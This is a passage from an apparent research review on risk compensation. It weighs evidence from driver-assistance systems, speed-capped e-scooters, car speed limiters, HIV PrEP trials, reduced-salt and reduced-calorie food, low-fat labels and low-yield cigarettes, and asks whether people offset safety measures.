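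This method can hide compensation. Suppose a group of cars has 100 skidding crashes and 100 other crashes a year. Stability control would prevent 40 of the skidding crashes, but drivers feel more secure and have 20% more crashes of both kinds. There are now 72 skidding crashes and 120 others. The ratio of skidding crashes to others has fallen by 40%, so the researcher reports the full engineering effect. But total crashes have fallen from 200 to only 192, instead of 160, so changed behaviour has offset 80% of the benefit.

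Studies that count crashes per registered car avoid this problem, and they have also found large falls in single-vehicle crashes. Stability control therefore seems to keep a good part of its benefit, but the share can't be calculated without a separate estimate of its engineering effect. The long-run benefit could be smaller if Näätänen and Summala are right that drivers speed up when they have fewer frights.

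Maheshri and Winston cite a simulation by Haus and colleagues in which automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, cut pedestrians' risk of death by as much as 85%. They compare this with a much smaller benefit in real traffic and attribute the difference partly to simulations that ignore behaviour. But their real-world figures cover a mixture of systems and count all accidents and single-vehicle fatal accidents, not pedestrian deaths, so the gap between the two sets of figures does not measure how much behaviour offset the benefit.

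### Nine years of Texas registrations

The real-world figures come from *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), which uses records of every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and every accident that police recorded there. The researchers used each car's identification number to find its trim, the version of a model that determines features such as the engine, seats and driver assistance. The assistance packages included emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot systems.

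The Acura MDX shows how the comparison works. The most expensive trim got driver assistance in the 2015 model year, the middle trim got it in 2018, and the cheapest never got it during the study. If buyers of the expensive trim are always more careful, they should have had fewer accidents before 2015 too. If all newer cars are safer, the cheapest trim should have improved as well. The equation removes both differences, and the change that remains when a trim gains driver assistance is the estimated effect.

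Cars with driver assistance available had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal accidents involving several vehicles was close to zero, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that these systems are better at preventing a car from hitting something than at preventing another car from hitting that car.

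The main threat to the result is that careful drivers may have switched to an expensive trim just when it gained driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues argue that people choose a trim for many reasons, such as leather seats. They also checked the characteristics of more than 200,000 owners. After a trim gained assistance, its buyers were slightly more likely to be male and married, and slightly more educated, but most of the changes were below 5%. Before they switched, people who later bought cars with assistance had crashed about as often as other drivers. These checks cannot measure caution directly, but they make it less likely that selection explains a fall of a third.

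The study estimates the effect of offering the systems, so it also includes cars whose buyers declined an optional package. The effect in cars that have the systems could be somewhat larger.

The Texas figures include the effect of any change in driving. If people with emergency braking texted more at the wheel, the extra accidents are already in the total. A regulator needs to know this net effect, but it does not show how much of the technology's benefit, if any, was lost to riskier driving. The table shows what the 14% fall in single-vehicle accidents would imply about that loss, depending on how much the technology would have reduced accidents had driving stayed the same.

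| Fall in accidents if nobody had changed how they drove | Feedback parameter, f | What drivers' reactions did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Added to the benefit |
| 14% | 0 | Left it unchanged |
| 20% | −0.3 | Removed 30% of it |
| 28% | −0.5 | Removed half of it |
| 70% | −0.8 | Removed 80% of it |

The result counts against a complete offset, at least over the years of the study. Maheshri and colleagues found no significant change in mileage, and the accidents they counted would have included any that came from extra travel. Both points weaken a reply Wilde could make, that people use up extra safety by travelling further.

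The study is also a poor test of whether people respond to protection they do not notice. Many buyers did not specifically choose the systems, which mostly came with a trim level they wanted for other reasons. But each package combined emergency braking, which drivers may never experience, with cruise control and warnings they cannot miss. The Texas figures are consistent both with Evans's claim that invisible changes produce no measurable response and with a moderate response to every part of the package.

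The benefit was larger for cars built a few years after a trim level first got driver assistance. Drivers may still have compensated more as they gained experience, because this result compares earlier and later versions of a car rather than following the same drivers over time. Better technology in the later versions could have hidden the effect.

### Insurance claims by Mazda owners

Insurance records include every insured car, whether or not it crashed, and can separate the features in more detail. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research group, of Mazda cars from model years 2015 to 2023. The simplest package, which had only front emergency braking with a collision warning, was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries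 to other people. The largest package was associated with 39% and 21% fewer, respectively, though the 21% figure was not statistically significant.

These claims are especially useful because they cover harm to people outside the car, whom Peltzman expected careless driving to harm. Emergency braking also protects those people directly, so the falls in claims do not rule out some compensation, but they suggest that any extra carelessness was too small to cancel the benefit to others.

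The larger packages came on newer cars with improved versions of the same systems, so it is hard to say how much each added feature contributed. Much of the reduction in property claims came from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents minor bumps in car parks. Drivers gain little by reversing less carefully, which may help the feature keep its benefit.

The average cost of a claim rose with most of the packages, because sensors are expensive to replace and because the systems mainly prevent slow, cheap crashes, so serious crashes make up a larger share of those that remain. Someone who looked only at cars that had crashed could wrongly conclude that the technology made accidents worse, an error Maheshri and Winston warn about.

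### Systems that drivers feel all the time

Drivers feel adaptive cruise control working throughout a trip, because it keeps adjusting their speed to the car ahead. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found that people drove faster with the system, came closer to other cars and braked harder. Ward and colleagues also found higher speeds and shorter gaps on a real motorway. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or distance, but four of their 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed.

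Drivers may also pay less attention. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 people on a test track to respond when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With adaptive cruise control, they responded in time to be safe about a third less often. The effect was strongest in people who scored high on sensation seeking, a liking for intense and risky experiences. These early studies had few drivers and used older technology, so they are better evidence that people change their behaviour than of how modern systems affect crashes.

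A later trial by IIHS and MIT gave drivers more time to get used to such systems. Streetsblog's *Study* reports that half the participants had adaptive cruise control for a month, while the other half also had lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both groups drove much as usual at first, but over the month they looked away from the road more, checked their phones and took a hand off the wheel. Drivers with lane centring were more than twice as likely to become inattentive as those with cruise control alone. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as people driving without assistance.

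Not all of this inattention is risk compensation. A driver may look away because the car feels safe, or just because he no longer has to steer. Either way, he benefits immediately from trusting the system, since he can read a message or rest his arms. Emergency braking offers no such benefit on an ordinary trip. The crash records cannot show how much this difference matters, because carmakers often sell steering assistance and emergency braking together.

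Warnings are also easy to notice, but they may make people more careful. Yang, Agarwal and Konana, in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, use data recorded by cars on the road to study how alerts affect driving beyond the seconds after they sound. They propose that less urgent alerts give drivers time to think about what they did and so improve their habits. If so, f would be above zero for a feature that drivers notice constantly. But drivers have to hear an alert for it to improve their habits. In the Mazda study, adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers did not reduce claims further, possibly because it worked only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 miles per hour.

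## Ride data from speed-limited e-scooters

Riders of a speed-limited scooter might make up for the lost speed by accelerating and braking harder. Choi and colleagues looked for this response in the records of Swing, the largest shared-scooter operator in South Korea, which withdrew its fastest riding mode in December 2023.

### Three modes on the same scooter

From February to November 2023, about a million people made 19.5 million trips on Swing's scooters in 52 cities. They chose one of three modes at the start of each trip. Turbo had no speed cap, Standard limited speed to about 25 km/h, and Economy limited it to about 20 km/h. The motor, brakes and frame were the same in all three modes. Riders chose Turbo for 52% of trips, Standard for 43% and Economy for 5%.

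Turbo trips had about twice as many harsh accelerations and decelerations as Standard trips. But people may pick Turbo because they are in a hurry or have a clear road ahead, so Choi and colleagues dealt with selection in two steps:

1. They modelled trips made before the withdrawal, adjusting for each rider's habits, the city, the month and circumstances such as riding at night. This gave a forecast of how much rarer harsh events would have been if every Turbo trip had been capped.
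2. They tested the forecast against what happened in December, by comparing cities that had relied on Turbo to different degrees. Turbo's share of trips in November ranged from 0.3% in Gimpo to 70% in Ansan, so Ansan should have improved most. The equation also compared riders' December trips with their own earlier ones.

The second step is stronger because riders could no longer choose Turbo by then, except on a few trips at the start of the month. The first step used 35,602 trips by 25,000 riders. Most of these riders appear only once, so their riding cannot be compared between two modes.

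### What counts as harsh

The scooters recorded their speed only about every ten seconds. Choi and colleagues counted a harsh event when the average acceleration or deceleration between two readings exceeded 0.5 metres per second squared, or a change of 18 km/h in ten seconds. The usual threshold for cars, 2 metres per second squared, would have required a change of 72 km/h, so they needed a lower one.

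The label "harsh" is misleading at this threshold, because a rider who slows gently from 20 km/h to a stop over ten seconds can trigger it, but one who makes an emergency stop from 15 km/h in one second cannot.

The cap also directly limits the number of harsh events. To register one in Economy mode, a rider has to go from almost standing still to almost full speed, or the reverse, between two readings. This probably explains much of the difference between Economy trips, which averaged 0.02 harsh accelerations, and Turbo trips, which averaged 0.48. A cap would reduce harsh events even if people rode exactly as before, although Choi and colleagues present them as behaviour that the cap does not restrict.

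The measure could also miss the response under study. Readings taken ten seconds apart can look the same whether a Standard rider accelerates to 25 km/h in three seconds or eight.

### The estimates

After the withdrawal of Turbo mode, the share of trips with at least one harsh acceleration fell by 6.2 percentage points in a city with average use of the mode, and the share with a harsh deceleration fell by 5.3 points. Choi and colleagues based these estimates on a sample of nearly two million trips by 75,058 riders.

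The forecast assumes that people rode capped scooters after the withdrawal as they had before it, so it can stand in for the engineering effect. Comparing it with the actual fall gives a rough value for the feedback parameter, f. The forecasts in the table include Choi and colleagues' adjustment for Turbo's smaller share of trips in the first sample.

| | Harsh acceleration | Harsh deceleration |
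|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall, in percentage points | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Estimated fall | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.2 to 9.3 | 1.4 to 9.2 |
| f | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Range of f, treating the forecast as exact | −0.3 to 1.1 | −0.8 to 0.4 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the cap worked mechanically and that riders did not offset it. Their deceleration figures count against a complete offset, but they are consistent with anything from riders offsetting 80% of the benefit to riders adding to it.

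Winter may also explain part of the fall. The equation removes any December change that all cities shared, but not a larger seasonal change in cities where Turbo was popular. Choi and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the withdrawal had happened in September or October, and found no fall in harsh events. This makes an earlier trend less likely, but it can't rule out a seasonal effect that begins in December. Comparing the same cities in a December when Turbo was still available would help test for one.

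The effect also seems to have been smaller in the largest cities. In a separate calculation, harsh accelerations fell by 1.7 points in metropolitan cities, compared with 5.2 points across all cities. Heavy traffic may have given Turbo riders there fewer chances to go fast. Choi and colleagues still suggest concentrating speed caps in dense city centres, because their maps show the largest improvements there.

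### Whether former Turbo riders rode harder

Choi and colleagues tested compensation more directly by following riders who lost Turbo. They compared 24,357 riders who had used Turbo in October or November and rode in a capped mode in December with 79,700 who had not used Turbo in that period. Using only capped trips, they measured how each rider's harsh events changed between the two periods.

Harsh events rose slightly among the former Turbo riders relative to the others, by 0.040 standard deviations for acceleration and 0.062 for deceleration. The groups are so large that the standard error is only about 0.007, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Choi and colleagues still call the groups "statistically and practically indistinguishable", because differences below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

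The differences may also matter in practice. If riders' changes varied about as much as single Standard trips do, the former Turbo riders had roughly 0.02 more harsh accelerations and 0.04 more harsh decelerations per trip. Moving from Turbo to Standard appears to prevent about 0.25 and 0.34 of these events per trip, respectively, so the increase would offset around a tenth of the benefit, which is small but in the direction expected under risk compensation.

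Harsh events on capped trips may have increased because riders began using capped modes on different roads, not because they compensated for the cap by changing how they rode. Riders who had Turbo available might have used Standard mainly on crowded streets. After Turbo was withdrawn, they had to use a capped mode on open roads too, where large changes of speed are more common.

The comparison also excludes riders who had used only Turbo before December, because it requires capped trips from both periods. These riders might have reacted most. The comparison covers a single month, which is too short to detect habits that develop slowly.

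### Losing an option instead of gaining protection

Regular users of Turbo mode would have noticed its withdrawal because the motor now stopped pulling at 25 km/h, so inattention is unlikely to explain why they compensated so little. Hedlund's condition of tight control is a better explanation, although the control applies only to speed.

Peltzman's argument applies differently here, because a cap removes the extra speed instead of making it safer, and the rider loses time. Turbo trips averaged 15.7 km/h and Standard trips 13.4 km/h. If the cap caused that whole difference, a 2 km trip would take about 80 seconds longer.

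Whether riders try to recover those 80 seconds depends on why they value time. If every minute is worth the same to a rider, running a red light to save 30 seconds is worth no more after the cap than before it. But if the rider has a train to catch, the lost time can make those 30 seconds much more valuable. A cap should therefore lead riders with deadlines to compensate more than riders who merely dislike long trips.

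Hard acceleration is a poor way to recover the time lost to the speed cap. Doubling acceleration from 1 to 2 metres per second squared saves 2.4 seconds per start for a rider accelerating to 35 km/h, but only 1.7 seconds for one capped at 25 km/h. The cap makes harsh starts less useful but does not change the delay from a red light.

Running a red light may also become less dangerous for the rider. If harm grows with the square of speed, crossing at 25 km/h instead of 35 roughly halves the expected harm. Peltzman argued that drivers speed more when crashes become less harmful, and the rider might run more red lights for the same reason. Choi and colleagues had no data on red lights, so they could not have detected this response.

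Unlike a speed limiter, lane-keeping assistance adds protection while leaving drivers free to speed. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes drivers who began speeding when a system helped them stay in their lane, which cancelled its safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit, although they could still go faster with less assistance.

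### Speed limiters in cars

Trials of speed limiters in cars lasted longer and covered more kinds of behaviour. Intelligent speed assistance (called intelligent speed adaptation in earlier research) uses the car's position and a digital map to warn drivers about the local speed limit or hold them to it.

Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues (2002), in *The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal in urban areas*, studied 284 cars in Lund, Sweden. For 5 to 11 months, the accelerator pushed back when the driver tried to exceed the speed limit. Drivers could override it by pressing harder but could not switch it off within the city.

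Average speeds between junctions on main streets fell by 2 km/h. Drivers did not approach junctions or turn faster than before, and they gave way at pedestrian crossings about as often as other motorists. Observers who rode with 28 of the drivers found that these drivers kept a better distance from the car ahead and gave way to pedestrians more often, but slowed down slightly less well before obstacles. The drivers may have driven more carefully because two observers were in the car. Too few of the equipped cars passed the monitored traffic lights to show whether their drivers ran more red lights.

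Most drivers in the trial had little reason to compensate, because their journeys took no longer. Their average speed including stops was 34.2 km/h before the trial and 34.4 km/h during it. City bus drivers, who had a timetable to keep, gave way to pedestrians less often when their buses had the system. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the idea that drivers compensate more when they have deadlines.

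British drivers gave similar results. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes a trial in which 79 people drove for a month with a speed limiter off, four months with it on and another month with it off. Speeding fell sharply while the limiter was on, but speeds below the limit hardly changed, so drivers did not make up time by going faster where they had previously driven below the limit. Overall, the reduction in speeding did not last once the limiter was off again.

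These drivers could easily notice the limiter. According to *Results of Field Trial 1*, it cancelled any demand for excess power, made the pedal vibrate and braked lightly if the car went about 10% over the limit. Their lack of compensation is therefore evidence about a measure people notice.

The drivers did report more time pressure, and they felt at greater risk when overtaking or driving in fast traffic. If that risk came from lacking the speed to finish overtaking, it would not be risk compensation. Drivers could also override the system by pressing a button, and those who most needed the system tended to override it most. People who can switch off the limit have less reason to make up time in other ways, so these trials may understate how people would respond to a strict cap.

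A Dutch trial was more like the scooter cap because its limiter prevented drivers from exceeding the speed limit. But in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, Katteler (2005) mainly studied whether the 120 drivers, who used the system for six weeks, accepted it.

Drivers may also change their speed on roads where a limiter does not work. The European Commission's *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)* mentions indications that they drive faster there, but calls the size of such side effects unclear. Drivers in Lund, however, said they had slowed down outside the test area on roads with limits up to 70 km/h. Their estimates are weak evidence, because they also believed their journeys had become longer when the recorded data showed no change.

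### Scooter injuries after a lower cap

Riders may respond to a speed cap in ways that speed sensors miss, such as running red lights, but injury records include the effects of those responses. In September 2021, Helsinki lowered the cap on shared scooters from 25 to 20 km/h during the day and to 15 km/h at night, and banned rentals on Friday and Saturday nights. *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions and the Incidence of Shared Electric Scooter Injuries* (Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues, 2023) compares the first eight months of 2021 with the same months of 2022. Injuries fell from 19 to 9 per 100,000 rides.

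The daytime figures are more useful for judging the cap, because it was the only restriction during those hours. Injuries fell by 38%, from 13 to 8 per 100,000 rides. Choi and colleagues cite Elvik's rule of thumb that 10% more speed leads to about 20% more injury crashes. Swing's Economy trips, which had the same 20 km/h cap, were about 20% slower on average than its Standard trips. If Helsinki's riders slowed as much, injuries should have fallen by about 36%, so there is no sign of an offset.

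However, the average Helsinki ride also became 15% shorter. If daytime rides shortened by the same proportion, daytime injuries per kilometre fell by only about 27%, which would imply an offset of around a quarter. The fleet also more than doubled in the busy season, and riders may have become more experienced. *Electric Scooter and Electric Bicycle Injuries in Children and Adolescents* therefore treats the link between the restrictions and the fall in injuries as provisional.

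Tampere, another Finnish city, lowered its cap from 25 to 15 km/h only at night. Liukkonen, Aarnikko and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries*, found almost no change in injuries per ride between the summers of 2021 and 2022. Night-time injuries rose from 105 to 110, while the number of rides at all hours grew by 13%. If average speeds at night had fallen by 40%, then by Elvik's rule, night-time injuries would have fallen by about 64%.

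Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall this large, unless night riding grew much faster than riding in general. But something other than risk compensation could explain it. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Micromobility* reports that 64 to 85% of scooter casualties result from falls without a collision. A drunk rider can still lose his balance at 15 km/h, so the rule, which comes from research on traffic speed and crashes, may not apply to him.

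### Pavements and private scooters

Riders may respond to a very low speed cap by moving from the road to the pavement. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior?*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, DC, where the cap was 10 miles per hour, and Austin, Texas, where it was 20. On roads without a bicycle lane, riders in Washington were 51% more likely than those in Austin to use the pavement, after adjustment for differences in riders and locations. More than 80% of riders in both cities used a bicycle lane where there was one.

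According to IIHS's *Low caps on e-scooter speeds encourage sidewalk riding* (2023), two thirds of riders in central Washington used the pavement where there was no bicycle lane, even though the city banned it there. This is behavioural adaptation, but probably not risk compensation, because riders limited to 10 miles per hour among much faster cars have good reason to feel less safe and leave the road. By protecting themselves, they may endanger pedestrians, but a collision might do less damage, since only 17% of pavement riders in Washington went at 10 miles per hour or more, compared with 41% in Austin. Comparing only two cities makes it hard to separate the effect of the cap from local habits.

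Riders can also avoid a cap by changing vehicles. A Seoul commuter who had bought a scooter told Asia Business Daily that online communities explain how to remove the speed limit and that it is easy to do alone. One buyer's remark does not show how common this is. If any riders left Swing for unlocked scooters, Choi and colleagues' data would miss any harsh braking or crashes that followed.

To detect that response, researchers would have to count injuries on private scooters as well as shared ones. Police records would not be enough. *Safety of Micromobility* (Cherry, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), which linked police and hospital records in Tennessee, found that falls involving no other vehicle cause the vast majority of injuries on electric scooters and bicycles, and that the police seldom hear of these falls.

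## Evidence from medicine, food, household products and flood defences

Few of the driving experiments hid the protection from the people who had it, but medical researchers do this routinely. In a placebo-controlled trial, some participants take a drug and others take an identical-looking pill that does nothing, and neither the participants nor the staff know who is taking which. If the drug prevents a disease, those who take it are protected without knowing.

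### A pill that might be a placebo

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Doctors worried that users would feel safe and give up condoms. From 2007, the iPrEx trial gave 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries a daily PrEP tablet or a placebo. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, looked for changes in participants' sexual behaviour.

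Syphilis cases can indicate such changes, because condoms help to prevent syphilis and PrEP does not. Over the whole trial, participants on the drug had 87 new cases in 1,668 person-years and those on the placebo had 89 in 1,722, or 5.2 per 100 person-years in both groups. With so few cases, the true rate on the drug could be anywhere from about 25% lower to 35% higher than on the placebo, but there is no sign that people responded to protection they could not recognise.

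This comparison does not show how people behave when they feel protected. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* points out that researchers cannot measure risk compensation by comparing the two groups of a placebo-controlled trial, since both groups are equally unsure what they are taking. Marcus and colleagues therefore also compared participants by what they believed. After 12 weeks, 25% thought they had the drug, 10% thought they had the placebo and 65% did not know. These beliefs were unrelated to what was in the pills.

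Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were no more likely to start having it than those who believed they had the placebo (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Those who believed they had the drug also did not become more careful than the others when they stopped taking the pills.

People who later believed they had the drug had reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, compared with 7.7 among those who later believed they had the placebo. Because of this existing difference, someone who looked only at behaviour during the trial might have concluded that feeling protected had led people to take more partners. Marcus and colleagues suggest that people who were already taking risks may instead have believed they had the drug as a way of worrying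 less about those risks.

However, few participants felt well protected. Nobody yet knew whether PrEP worked, and only 177 people both believed they had the drug and rated it as highly effective. For them, the confidence interval was 0.3 to 2.1, which includes a doubling of risk. Staff also gave everyone monthly counselling about safer sex. The trial is therefore good evidence about protection people do not know they have, but weak evidence about protection they trust.

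### When people know they have the drug

In later studies, people knew they were taking PrEP. In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (2016), McCormack, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 544 men in England to start PrEP immediately or after a year. At the end of that year, 21% of the men given PrEP reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those still waiting. About a quarter of the men did not return the questionnaire, but the difference looks like risk compensation by a minority.

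It hardly affected the benefit. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, and the immediate group's infection rate was 86% lower. McCormack and colleagues think none of the three was taking the drug when he became infected.

PrEP is so effective that its benefit is hard to cancel, as with the head restraint in motor racing. Marcus and colleagues cite an estimate from a modelling study that daily PrEP reduces the risk of HIV infection by 96 to 99%. If the reduction is 97%, a user who doubles his exposure to HIV offsets only about 3% of the benefit, and he would have to increase his exposure about 33-fold to offset all of it.

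PrEP does not protect against gonorrhoea or chlamydia, so if exposure to them doubles, the risk doubles too. Like pedestrian deaths in research on car safety, these infections are harms that the safety measure does not prevent but riskier behaviour could increase. In the English trial, men with PrEP had more diagnoses, but they also had more tests. After adjusting for the number of tests, McCormack and colleagues found no difference in rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia, although the data are compatible with a rise of more than a third in the odds.

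In a French and Canadian trial, participants took PrEP or a placebo around the time of sex without knowing which, and some later continued with pills they knew to be PrEP. *Changes in Sexual Behaviors in Men Who Have Sex with Men* reports that the odds of anal sex without a condom were 32% higher in this later phase. But participants also had fewer partners, and their latest partner was less likely to be a casual one they did not know. They may have replaced condom use with more caution about partners.

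*Efficacy, safety, and effect on sexual behaviour of on-demand pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Molina, Charreau and colleagues, 2017) found that condom use kept falling during the open phase. The share of participants who had not used a condom the last time they had receptive anal sex rose from 77% to 86% over 18 months, though the later figure comes from far fewer people. HIV infections were still 97% less frequent than in the placebo group of the earlier phase.

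*Give PrEP a chance* argues that researchers should look for risk compensation in lost effectiveness, but that most have looked only for changed behaviour. Measured by lost effectiveness, the offset for HIV is very small. That measure is too narrow for a health service, which also has to treat any gonorrhoea that results from changed behaviour.

### Whether the pill came first

Outside trials, people choose when to start PrEP. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compared infections before and after 1,326 people in the Copenhagen region started taking PrEP. Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35 to 81 per 100 person-years. Much of the increase was due to testing, which roughly tripled. Adjusted for age and testing, the increase was 35%.

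Infections had begun to increase 10 to 20 weeks before people took their first PrEP pill, so feeling protected is unlikely to have started the rise. Von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks. Danish rules encourage this pattern, because a recent infection is one way to qualify.

The timing does not establish what happened after people started PrEP. The adjusted rise is 91% instead of 35% if the comparison leaves out the six months before the first pill. The 91% figure includes the change in people's lives that led them to seek PrEP, while the 35% figure uses a baseline that this change had already raised. Without the drug, some users might have become more careful again after a few months. Von Schreeb and colleagues also define risk compensation as a complete offset, so their data are stronger evidence against Wilde's theory than against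 a partial response.

In Los Angeles, *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* followed young Black and Hispanic men who had routine tests whether or not they were on PrEP. The men reported that they had sex without a condom with about 2.5 more partners in each six months on the drug, but they did not have more infections. PrEP users also sought more tests, which may have offset the added risk by getting them treated sooner, so that they passed on fewer infections.

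Sex workers, like racing drivers, have a financial reason to compensate, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly chose women in Dakar for early referral to PrEP. Three to eight months later, these women were 11 percentage points more likely than the others to report using condoms with all of their last three clients. But the analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, and some may have overstated their condom use to please the interviewers.

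*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* avoids that problem by using biological markers of exposure to semen, and also found no increase in unprotected sex. It applies Hedlund's four conditions for compensation. The women knew about the drug and could probably have stopped insisting on condoms, but many missed pills and may not have felt protected. Other people already take few precautions, so they have little caution to give up. At the start of *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, a study of African women, 89% had not used a condom the last time they had sex. A year later, the figure was 88%.

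Nobody imposed PrEP on these people, so the studies test only whether noticing protection matters. It seems to matter, since participants showed no detectable change in behaviour when they did not know whether they were taking the drug, while several studies in which they knew found less condom use.

### Taking salt out of meals

Food manufacturers can change a recipe without asking their customers, so food is a good place to look for responses to an imposed measure. For *Failure to Compensate Decreased Dietary Sodium With Increased Table Salt Usage* (1987), Beauchamp, Bertino and Engelman fed 11 students in a hospital research centre for 13 weeks. For ten of those weeks, the kitchen cut the sodium in their food by about half. Each student could add as much salt as they liked from their own shaker, which staff secretly weighed every day.

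The students put back less than 20% of the missing sodium. The averages imply about 13%, since sodium from the shakers rose from about 3 to 12 millimoles a day while sodium in the food fell by about 70. One student replaced nearly all of the missing salt and another replaced none. Shaker use showed no upward trend over the ten weeks, which is evidence against a slow return to their old sodium intake.

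Beauchamp and colleagues hid the weighing from the students but told them beforehand that the meals would contain less salt, and many students said the food did not taste as good. The experiment therefore tested an imposed measure that people noticed, and the measure still kept at least four fifths of its benefit.

The likely reason is that salt from a shaker sits on the surface of the food, where the tongue tastes it immediately, while much of the salt cooked into a dish is never tasted. A small amount from the shaker restores much of the flavour, so students who wanted saltier food could get it without undoing the diet. *Limited compensation by table salt for reduced salt within a meal* gives the same explanation for a similar result. People added 1.40 grams of salt to an unsalted meal and 0.36 grams to a salted one, which made up for 22% of the difference between the meals.

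People replace a similar share of missing calories, at least for a few days. *Calorie reformulation* (Robinson, Khuttan and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 experiments in which researchers served food with fewer calories per gram, for example by adding water or vegetables. When researchers changed only some of the day's food, serving 100 fewer calories led people to eat about 77 fewer over the day, an offset of 23%.

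Many of the eaters probably did not notice the change, but about a third of the experiments neither hid their purpose nor checked whether people could tell the foods apart. None of the experiments lasted longer than two weeks. Robinson and colleagues found some inconsistent signs that the benefit was smaller in longer experiments, perhaps because people gradually learn how filling a food is. *Energy compensation following consumption of sugar-reduced products* offers similar evidence. Its model predicted that people would weigh 2.4 kg less on sugar-reduced products than on regular ones, but no such difference appeared.

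Hunger could produce this response even in someone who has never thought about the health effects of sugar and does not know why lunch was less filling.

### The words "low fat"

A label can change what people believe about a food without changing the food. In *Information About the Fat Content of Preloads Influences Energy Intake*, Shide and Rolls (1995) gave 48 women yogurt half an hour before lunch. On different days, each woman had a low-fat yogurt with few calories, a low-fat yogurt with many calories, a high-fat yogurt with many calories, or no yogurt. Half the women saw accurate fat labels, and the other half saw no labels.

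The two high-calorie yogurts provided similar amounts of energy, so they are the useful comparison. Women who saw the labels ate more at lunch after the low-fat one, while women who saw no labels ate less after it. The label therefore seems to have reversed the response, and the women who had read "low fat" still ate more when dinner was included.

This is what we would expect if people treat a virtuous choice as permission to indulge. It is also the best evidence from food that a belief about protection can matter more than the protection itself. The women whose yogurt was labelled low-fat had not saved any calories by eating it, so they were compensating for a saving they had not made, like a driver who speeds up because he trusts equipment that does not work.

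Other experiments give less consistent results. Shemilt, Hendry and Marteau (2017), in *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, combined five comparisons with 680 participants and found no clear effect of low-fat labels on how much people ate. The effect was substantial when each person saw both kinds of label, but close to zero when each person saw only one. Seeing both may have made the label more noticeable or let participants guess what the researchers expected.

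The most famous result comes from an experiment by Wansink and Chandon, described in *Systematic review of the impact of nutrition claims*, in which guests at a reception reportedly ate 28% more M&M's from a bowl labelled "low-fat". Eating that much more would cancel the benefit of a recipe that cut calories by 22%. But Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, so the finding deserves little weight unless it is replicated.

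A manufacturer who wants to improve people's diets may therefore do better to change a recipe quietly than to advertise the change. However, people who want a low-fat product cannot seek it out if the change is not advertised.

### Smokers who inhale more

Low-yield cigarettes are the hardest case for the idea that people must notice a protection before they offset it. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which dilute the smoke with air, so a testing machine that takes identical puffs from every cigarette records less tar and nicotine. But smokers can draw harder or puff more often than the machine does, or cover the holes with their lips and fingers.

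Benowitz, Hall and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood (*Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine*, 1983). Cotinine levels depended on how many cigarettes people smoked but not on the nicotine yield recorded by machine. Because tar comes with the nicotine, smokers who make up the missing nicotine also take in much of the missing tar. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Compensation by smokers therefore cancelled nearly all of the intended gain.

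Smokers knew they had bought a "light" brand, and Shemilt and colleagues report that large majorities picked such packs as less harmful. Some may have felt safe enough to put off quitting, which would be ordinary risk compensation. But craving is enough to explain the deeper puffs, because a smoker who is short of nicotine inhales until the craving stops, whatever he believes about tar. He would presumably do the same if the manufacturer had added the holes without telling him.

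Evans's claim that people do not respond to invisible safety changes holds only if "invisible" means that they cannot sense any effect of the change, which is a much stricter condition than not knowing a measure exists. A side-guard beam meets this condition because it takes away nothing the driver wants. Smokers miss the nicotine when they use a ventilated filter, so the filter does not meet it.

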